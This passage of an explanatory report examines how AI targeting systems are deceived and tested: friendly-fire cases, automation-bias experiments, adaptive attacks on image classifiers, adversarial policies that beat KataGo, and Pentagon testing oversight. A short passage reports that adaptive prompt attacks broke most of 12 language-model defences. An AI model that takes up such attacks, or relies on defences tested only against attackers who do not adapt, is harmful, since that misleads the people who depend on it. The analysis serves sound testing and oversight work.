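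More than twenty years later, the cruiser USS Gettysburg had more equipment for identifying friendly forces, but much of it was not working. On 22 December 2024 the ship fired two missiles at F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind a second jet. The cruiser had mistaken the destroyed jet for an anti-ship missile like those the Houthi movement in Yemen had fired at the carrier's group that night.

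Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's 152-page investigation, reports that the jets were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly". Observers on the cruiser thought all friendly aircraft had landed. They also wrongly believed that two systems were working: the one that asks an aircraft to identify itself, and Link 16, the data link that ships and aircraft use to share their positions. Both had failed repeatedly in the weeks before.

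TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the sailors on watch did not know the identification system was down. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar on an early-warning aircraft overhead was giving trouble. The captain nominally had several independent sources, but they failed at the same time, and a friendly jet's missing reply looked the same as a missile's.

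Automated fusion has this problem too. Software that treats a missing signal as evidence that an aircraft is hostile will make the same mistake as the Patriot and Gettysburg crews. It has to check whether each source is working before it can draw a conclusion from a missing signal. An opponent could also block identification signals deliberately by jamming them.

Gettysburg's crew also had trouble stopping once they started firing. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but Air Force Times reports that the officer in charge of the strike group's watch did not give the order to hold fire until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The cruiser had operated with the carrier's group on only 7 of the previous 45 days. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training,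 poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, which suggests nobody challenged the decision firmly enough.

The investigators still held the captain responsible. They concluded that his decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him, and that people at several levels could have prevented it. According to TWZ, the Navy has since spent more than $55 million fixing faults in the ships' combat system, some of which affected the whole fleet.

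People can also overrule a machine that is right. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

### Experiments on following a machine's advice

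Accidents show that crews sometimes accept a wrong label, but not how often. Horowitz and Kahn tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

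People who knew very little about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Participants who had identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answer 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had got them all wrong. A changed answer may correct a mistake or introduce one, so these figures do not measure how well people catch a machine's errors.

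Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it in about 8% of their answers and the public in about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI. This suggests that training can help, though the cadets also had more experience with AI and took the test three years later.

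The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably too high. The analysis covers 1,592 trials, close to the roughly 1,560 times that the 702 members of the public should have received AI advice in the five easier rounds. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant, who then had no reason to change their answer. The 8% and 18% figures may likewise understate how often people abandon a right answer, because they seem to include participants who were already wrong when the AI agreed with them.

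Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) than when they said it was still in testing (4.6%). Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible if its errors are accidental, but riskier if an opponent has found a trick that the tests missed, because the good test record then makes people more likely to accept the false label. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review of earlier experiments, which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied.

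Human checkers may also catch fewer errors when disagreeing with the AI takes more effort. In *Bias in the loop*, a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task, participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct each error they flagged. An approval screen that requires a written reason to refuse but only one click to approve could have a similar effect.

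None of this shows how a tired crew would behave under fire. The cadets were volunteers in a twelve-minute survey, and Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". The comparison of errors also used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft's features for themselves. In the harder rounds, the experimenters hid one feature completely, so participants could not always tell whether the advice was right. The harder rounds are closer to the situation of a Patriot crew looking at a symbol on a radar screen.

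### When a person adds protection

How much a human check helps depends on what the reviewer can see. In an invented example, software flags 100 objects as targets, of which 80 are real targets and 20 are decoys. One reviewer has live pictures from another aircraft and time to study them, and approves 90% of the real targets and 20% of the decoys. Of the 76 approved strikes, 4 (about 5%) would hit decoys. Another reviewer sees only the software's label and a map position, and approves 95% of everything. Of those 95 strikes, 19 (20%) would hit decoys, the same share as with no check, even though a person approved every strike.

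The kind of deception matters as much as the reviewer's diligence.

| Deception | What the reviewer sees | Does the check help? |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern computed to fool the recogniser | The camera picture | Usually, because such patterns seldom mislead people |
| A realistic dummy | The camera picture, from far away | Not much |
| A false radar echo | The radar display | Not much, because the display shows the same echo |
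| A false radar echo | A camera picture from another aircraft | Usually |
| A hidden target | Only objects that the software has flagged | No |

Human approval therefore works better against the adversarial patterns that worry computer scientists than against the dummies and false echoes that armies have used for decades. A person who reviewed the radio intercept and the thermal picture of the heated tent in Alaska would have been looking at two pieces of planted evidence.

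A reviewer also rejects some real targets, as the careful reviewer in the example did with eight. Every check takes time, during which a launcher can drive away or a missile can arrive. When there are only seconds to decide, people can contribute more beforehand, by keeping the automatic mode off while friendly aircraft are returning and making sure everyone on watch knows which identification systems have failed.

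Even an imperfect check can make deception more expensive. A printed pattern or a crude dummy may be enough to fool software that decides alone, but if a person also examines a clear image, the dummy has to fool both. Such a dummy will probably cost more to build, so the opponent can afford fewer of them, and a defender who sometimes falls for one will waste less ammunition.

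## Can testing show that a weapon will withstand deception?

A second sensor or a human reviewer can make a weapon harder to deceive, but a commander needs to know how much harder before relying on it. Armed forces usually find out by testing. Tests measure fairly well how often a weapon fails by accident. It is much harder to test how it will perform against an opponent who has studied it and can choose what its sensors detect.

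### What 300 clean trials prove

Reliability testers put a weapon through many independent trials and count the failures. If it fails in a share *p* of trials, the chance that *n* trials pass without any failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A weapon that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If it does complete them without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below about 1%. For any long run without failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a close approximation of this 95% upper limit.

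The limit applies only to conditions like those in the trials, and it provides little information about rare faults. The table shows the chance that 300 trials will reveal a fault, depending on how often natural scenes trigger it.

| Scenes that trigger the fault | Chance of seeing it in 300 trials | Trials needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | about 3,000 |
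| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | about 30,000 |

A fault that appears in 1 of 10,000 scenes hardly matters unless an opponent finds it and sets up the same scene repeatedly. If the opponent manages this in one engagement out of five, and the weapon then errs nine times in ten, the failure rate is 18%, or 1,800 times the natural rate. No one could have predicted that figure from the 300 trials, because it depends on what the opponent knows and does.

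A weapon may also have many such faults, and an opponent has to find only one. A weapon with 50 of them, each triggered by a different 1 in 10,000 scenes, would fail in 0.5% of natural scenes and still have a 22% chance of passing all 300 trials.

Simulation makes larger samples affordable, since running 30,000 scenes on a computer costs far less than staging 300 on a range. But even a very large set of ordinary scenes may never include a pattern computed to fool the system or a purpose-built dummy, so someone has to think of these deceptions and add them.

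### What a red team's failure means

A red team deliberately looks for such faults. If it finds one, it has proved that the weapon can be deceived under the test conditions. The weapon may still be vulnerable if the team finds none, because the team may have run out of time or ideas.

Comparing the results of two teams that work separately gives some idea of how many tricks both have missed. Suppose one team finds 12 tricks and the other finds 10, with six on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's tricks. If it has also found about half of all the possible tricks, the total is about 20, and the two teams have found 16 of them. With only one trick on both lists, the same reasoning gives a total of about 120, of which the teams have found 21. Biologists estimate animal populations this way. The estimate will usually be too low here, because both teams tend to find the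 easy tricks first.

Test results also depend on what the red team knows. An attacker who doesn't know about a defence will often fail against it, which makes the defence look better than it is. Testers therefore learn more by giving at least one team the model and a full description of the defence, and asking that team to design an attack against it. Researchers call this adaptive evaluation. It may overstate what a real opponent could do, but opponents capture equipment and recruit spies, so a defence that works only while it is secret can fail suddenly.

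### Defences that did not last

Computer scientists learned to insist on adaptive evaluation after many published defences failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers, all just accepted by a leading conference. Seven worked mainly by preventing attackers from measuring how small changes to an image shift the model's score, for instance by adding randomness, but left the classifiers' errors in place. The researchers estimated those shifts by other means, and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

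Adversarial training held up better. The best version they tested still labelled 47% of small photographs correctly while under attack.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) repeated the exercise with 13 newer defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. By then most designers of defences were trying to test their own work with adaptive attacks, yet all 13 defences proved much weaker than reported. No single attack worked against every defence, so the researchers had to work out what each one relied on and build an attack to suit it. An automated set of standard attacks therefore can't replace people who understand the system.

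Defences have improved since then. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reported that their best adversarially trained network correctly labelled about 74% of the same kind of small photographs under attack. It still mislabelled roughly a quarter of them, although the attack, as in the 2018 test, could change each pixel by no more than about 3% of its range.

Defences for language models have failed in a similar way. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defences against prompts meant to make a model misbehave. Most of the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Language models are not target recognisers, but the developers had made the same mistake of testing against attackers who did not adapt.

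### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Since a red team can never try everything, some researchers try to prove that no attack of a certain kind can work. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) did this for image classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Their program makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each and takes the most common label. If that label wins by a wide margin, a small change to the picture cannot overturn it. They proved that the label is safe against any change smaller than

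*R* = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where *σ* is the strength of the noise, *p* is the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a distance along the normal bell curve. With *σ* at 0.5 and a label that wins 90% of the copies, *R* is 0.64.

*R* is the total change to the picture, calculated by squaring the change in each pixel, adding up the squares and taking the square root. In a black-and-white picture with values from 0 for black to 1 for white, turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1, so a guarantee of 0.64 doesn't cover even that. It protects against faint changes spread over the whole image, but a sticker on a vehicle changes the picture by far more than 0.64.

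Other guarantees do cover stickers, within limits. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) blanks out parts of the picture in turn, so that at least one version hides the whole patch, and compares the resulting labels. On a large collection of everyday photographs, it could guarantee the right label for 62% of pictures against any square patch that covered 2% of the image. As a weapon approached its target, the patch would soon exceed that size, because halving the distance increases the patch's share of the picture from 2% to 8%.

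A mathematical guarantee that small changes to a picture will not change its label does not help against a good dummy. A dummy tank is a whole object that looks like a tank, so a recogniser that labels it "tank" is doing what its developers trained it to do.

Engineers can prove more about the simple rules around a recogniser than about the recogniser itself. They may be able to show that the software will never release a weapon outside a set area or after a set time, whatever the recogniser reports. Such a proof assumes that the weapon's position data are correct, so an opponent who falsifies them could still defeat the area limit. But this single assumption is well understood, and engineers can check the position with a second means of navigation.

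### Superhuman programs that lose to a trick

Research on the board game Go suggests that even a very good system can have serious faults. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public and far better than any human player. They trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This program could query KataGo's network without limit but had no access to the network's internal values.

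The first attacker tricked the Go program KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that chose moves without looking ahead, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Even so, amateurs easily beat the attacker.

The researchers then gave KataGo a rule against passing too early, which barely affected its playing strength, and trained a new attacker. This attacker exploited an unrelated fault by getting KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones. KataGo failed to detect that the group was about to be captured. Human experts learned to use the same trick without a computer's help, and it also worked on other superhuman programs that the attacker had never played.

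KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions from this ring attack, and the new networks defended well against the original attacker. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports on tests in which researchers trained new attackers against these networks. In the table, "visits" are roughly the number of positions that KataGo examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

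| KataGo network | Its defence | Visits | Attack | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest in 2022 | None | No search | Early pass | 99.9% |
| Same | Rule against early passing | No search | Ring | 100% |
| Same | Rule against early passing | 4,096 | Ring | 96% |
| May 2023 | Training on ring positions | 4,096 | Ring, retrained | 47% |
| December 2023 | More of the same training | 512 | Gift of two stones | 91% |
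| May 2024 | More of the same training | 65,536 | Ring, newly trained | 56% |

The defence forced attackers to retrain, and some won less often, but they could still beat KataGo. Against the December 2023 network, they found a new trick in which KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones. The researchers also tried several rounds of attack and retraining, as well as a different type of network, but new attackers beat both.

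Ordinary testing would have missed this weakness, because strong players don't play the strange moves that defeat the Go program KataGo. It could have played 300 games against the world's best professionals and lost few or none, and testers would have called it extremely reliable.

The comparison with weapons has limits. The Go attackers could play as many games as they wanted against a copy of the program, while someone trying to deceive a weapon normally gets few attempts, unless they have obtained the weapon's computer, as has happened with Russian ones in Ukraine. They also can't control a camera's view as precisely as a Go player places stones. In other ways, KataGo was easier to defend than a weapon. The rules of Go never change, KataGo learned from millions of games against a strong opponent (itself), and its developers knew exactly which trick they were training against. Developers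 of a targeting system have less data and face an opponent who can bring in objects nobody has seen before.

### What the Pentagon requires

In 2012, the US Department of Defense wrote in its first directive on autonomy in weapons that testing, training and doctrine would "ensure" that these weapons work as expected "against adaptive adversaries". Under the 2023 version, these measures need only "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre (2023) calls a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, because no test can ensure that a weapon will work as expected against opponents who adapt. But the directive doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient, and leaves a senior official to oversee how minimum thresholds for risk and reliability are set.

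The 2023 version also added that these adversaries take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". This limit is sensible because it spares testers from preparing for every attack that works on an image file. But someone has to decide in advance which countermeasures are practicable, and researchers still disagree about methods as basic as printed patterns. If testers wrongly exclude a countermeasure, a weapon could pass its tests and later be defeated by it.

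DoD applies these testing requirements to all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however it buys them. Systems that use AI must be able to resist "adversarial attacks and spoofing". Before senior officials approve an autonomous weapon for fielding, they must verify that testers have assessed it under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. They must also verify that someone will watch for changes in its surroundings, data or use that could make it fail. The assessment must be more demanding when a wrong engagement could have worse consequences.

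It is unclear how often this senior review has taken place. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed one. Either none had met the criteria, or the Pentagon had waived the review, which the deputy secretary may do when the military need is urgent.

The directive is under revision. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 that ordered the update also requires annual reviews afterward, the first fixed schedule in the directive's history according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security published proposals for it, and the Pentagon's 90-day deadline passed in early September. The proposals concern definitions, such as whether a drone sent to attack one formation of tanks may still hunt them after they scatter. The answer affects testing because the enemy has more chances to use dummies against a weapon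 that has to find scattered tanks than against one that attacks a formation in plain view.

### GARD and SABER

DARPA has paid for two attempts to make this kind of testing practical. GARD, the programme that Draper ran, produced shared tools. One, Armory, repeatedly runs chosen attacks against chosen defences so that teams can compare results. Another is a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patterns in everyday scenes. With tools like these, a developer can discard a weak defence in days. Passing the standard attacks is only a first step, though, because each of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke needed an attack designed specifically for it.

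GARD's researchers mostly tested models, while SABER, the newer programme, is meant to test complete military systems. Its red team will combine physical objects, attacks on the model, ordinary hacking and electronic warfare. If the team can jam a radio link for a minute, for example, it may only need a pattern that fools the camera briefly.

SABER's comparison of well-informed and poorly informed attackers should also help the Pentagon interpret its other test results. If full knowledge raises attackers' success rate from 5% to 50%, a test that assumes full knowledge exaggerates the danger from most opponents. If the rate rises only from 45% to 50%, the same test gives a fair estimate of the danger from nearly all of them.

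### Who checks the tests

The armed services and their contractors run most tests of American weapons. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, approves the plans for major programmes and judges the results independently of the people who want to buy the weapon. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, studied the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

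| | Before the cuts | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian posts in GAO's table | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Posts for land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Posts for air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Posts for cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

GAO's starting figure is lower than the 126 in Hegseth's order, perhaps because it leaves out some kinds of post, but both counts fall to 30. The office also went from overseeing 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. Not all of that drop is lost oversight, because some of the programmes removed had finished testing, merged or ended.

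Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes to cover, often in fields they did not know well, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Defense News reports that staff pointed to gaps in electronic warfare, the expertise needed to judge tests involving jamming or false radar echoes. It also stresses that GAO identified a risk but did not find a faulty weapon that had been missed.

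The office may have the least oversight of the new weapons that are most likely to use learned recognition. The military buys many of them through a faster route for prototypes and rapid fielding. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 programmes on that route. The directive's testing requirements also apply to the other 95 or so, but the service that wants the weapon largely decides whether it has met them. Hegseth defended this trade-off in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The trade-off makes sense if the main danger is that a useful weapon arrives late, but a weapon that an enemy can trick into attacking friendly troops adds to operational risk.

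The Pentagon's AI office has a similar staff shortage. The office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the AI office's responsible AI division is supposed to build trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring, and the Pentagon has 378 reported uses of AI.

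### Britain and NATO

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), which sets out the principles of Britain's Ministry of Defence, requires systems that use AI to be reliable, robust and secure. The ministry must also keep reviewing and testing them, particularly when they learn or move to a new setting. A 2024 directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, turns these principles into instructions for project teams. Britain has also ratified the First Additional Protocol, which obliges it to check whether each new weapon would be lawful to use. That check depends on test results if it is unclear whether the weapon can tell a tank from a bus.

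NATO's 2021 AI principles call for testing and assurance throughout a system's life, but only within the uses its owners have defined. In its revised AI strategy of 2024, the alliance promised a testing network shared by its members. This could help smaller countries, which can't all afford a skilled red team. It could also lead several armies to buy the same weapon based on one set of tests, and any fault those tests missed would then affect all of those armies.

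The British principles, NATO's principles and the American directive don't set a maximum failure rate. The American directive is more specific than the other two about enemies who adapt and about retesting a weapon after a change.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

RAND's argument that militaries can live with deception depends on repairing models within days or weeks. The directive supports fast repair by requiring officials to confirm, before a weapon is fielded, that developers can reprogram it quickly. But it also requires testing after each change to make sure that no critical safety feature has got worse. These requirements conflict because retraining a model to fix one problem can change how it behaves on unrelated objects.

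A range that can stage 10 independent approaches a day needs a month to complete 300. If developers update the model every month, testers will finish with one version just as the next arrives. They could cut the field trials to 60 and finish in six days, but if the update had raised the failure rate from 1% to 3%, there would still be a 16% chance that all 60 would pass.

An update may need approval as well as testing. A modified autonomous weapon must go through senior review again if its algorithms or the expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those covered by the earlier approval. A fix for a new enemy trick could qualify, but the directive doesn't define "substantially", and developers have an incentive to call retraining routine. If officials always accepted that, a weapon could change a great deal in small steps without a second review.

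Waiting for complete test results is not always safer. If the enemy is already using a trick that fools the old version, every day of testing keeps a weapon with a known fault in use. The force can avoid choosing between that version and one that is not fully tested by withdrawing the weapon's permission to select its own targets and having a person approve each attack until the new version passes. This works for a drone that can operate either way and has a radio link that survives jamming. A weapon that can only act alone would have to stay on the ground or fly only where a mistake would do little harm.

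Testers can also save time by dividing the work. Each night a computer can run every known trick against the newest version to catch updates that bring back old faults. Field trials can then concentrate on what the simulator reproduces badly, such as glare, vibration and dust. Developers can keep limits on area and time in separate software that updates to the recogniser never touch, so testers don't have to verify those limits again.

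Testers also need to keep some tricks secret from the developers. If the red team hands over every trick it finds, developers will train on them all, and the next version will pass the same test without necessarily resisting anything new. After KataGo's developers trained it on the ring attack, the original attacker stopped working, and only a newly trained attacker revealed the remaining weakness. Secret tricks also become less useful with repeated testing, because developers gradually learn what they are as version after version is rejected.

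Testing also has to continue once a weapon is in service, because the enemy will change even if the model stays the same. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that when a survey asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one use of AI each, three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output. GAO had already recommended involving testers earlier and more often. In a December 2025 report, it described the test system's role as "reactive" and said that better policies could make it more proactive.

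### What a sound test report would state

A commander who reads that a weapon "achieved 87% accuracy in realistic conditions" learns almost nothing about how well it withstands deception. The table shows what a more useful report would contain, using the example of an invented munition that searches for armoured vehicles.

| Subject | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | The exact model and software tested, and the date of the last change |
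| Conditions | 200 separate approaches over dry farmland in daylight, none over towns or snow |
| Attackers' knowledge | One team had the model and a description of its defences; another had only public information |
| Attackers' effort | Six people per team for eight weeks, with ten days on the range |
| Failures to hit real targets | Of 120 real vehicles, it missed nine and fired too early at three |
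| Strikes on false targets | It hit 14 of 80 dummies |
| Permitted use | Farmland in daylight, at least five kilometres from any town, until the model changes or six months pass |

The munition did the right thing in 174 of 200 approaches, or 87%, but that figure depends on how many dummies the testers put out. In the test, 11% of the munition's hits were on dummies. On a battlefield with three dummies for every real vehicle, 37% of its hits would be on dummies. A commander can work out this share only if the test report separates misses from strikes on the wrong object.

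The report should also state how uncertain each figure is. With 80 trials, the true rate for those dummies could be anywhere from about 10% to 28%. The test gives no rate for dummies the red team didn't think of, so readers have to judge that risk from the red team's effort and knowledge. Eight weeks of work by people with a copy of the model is fairly strong evidence of how the weapon would perform against a hurried opponent, but weak evidence of how it would perform against a state that has captured the weapon and spent a year on it.

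Readers should be able to trace each limit on use to the tests. If nobody tested the weapon over snow, it should not search for targets on its own there, even if its developers expect it to work. The minimum distance from towns should reflect how far the munition strayed after it lost a target, and the expiry date should reflect how quickly the enemy has been changing its methods. Commanders will sometimes have good reasons to exceed these limits, but they would then know they were relying on a guess.

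A complete test report would help an enemy because it would list the deceptions that worked. The details therefore have to stay secret, so it is important that someone independent can read them. A defence bill before Congress in 2026 would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and to share details of its AI safety testing with lawmakers, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The public could still learn the number of trials, how much the attackers knew and where the weapon is allowed to operate, without learning which dummies it struck.
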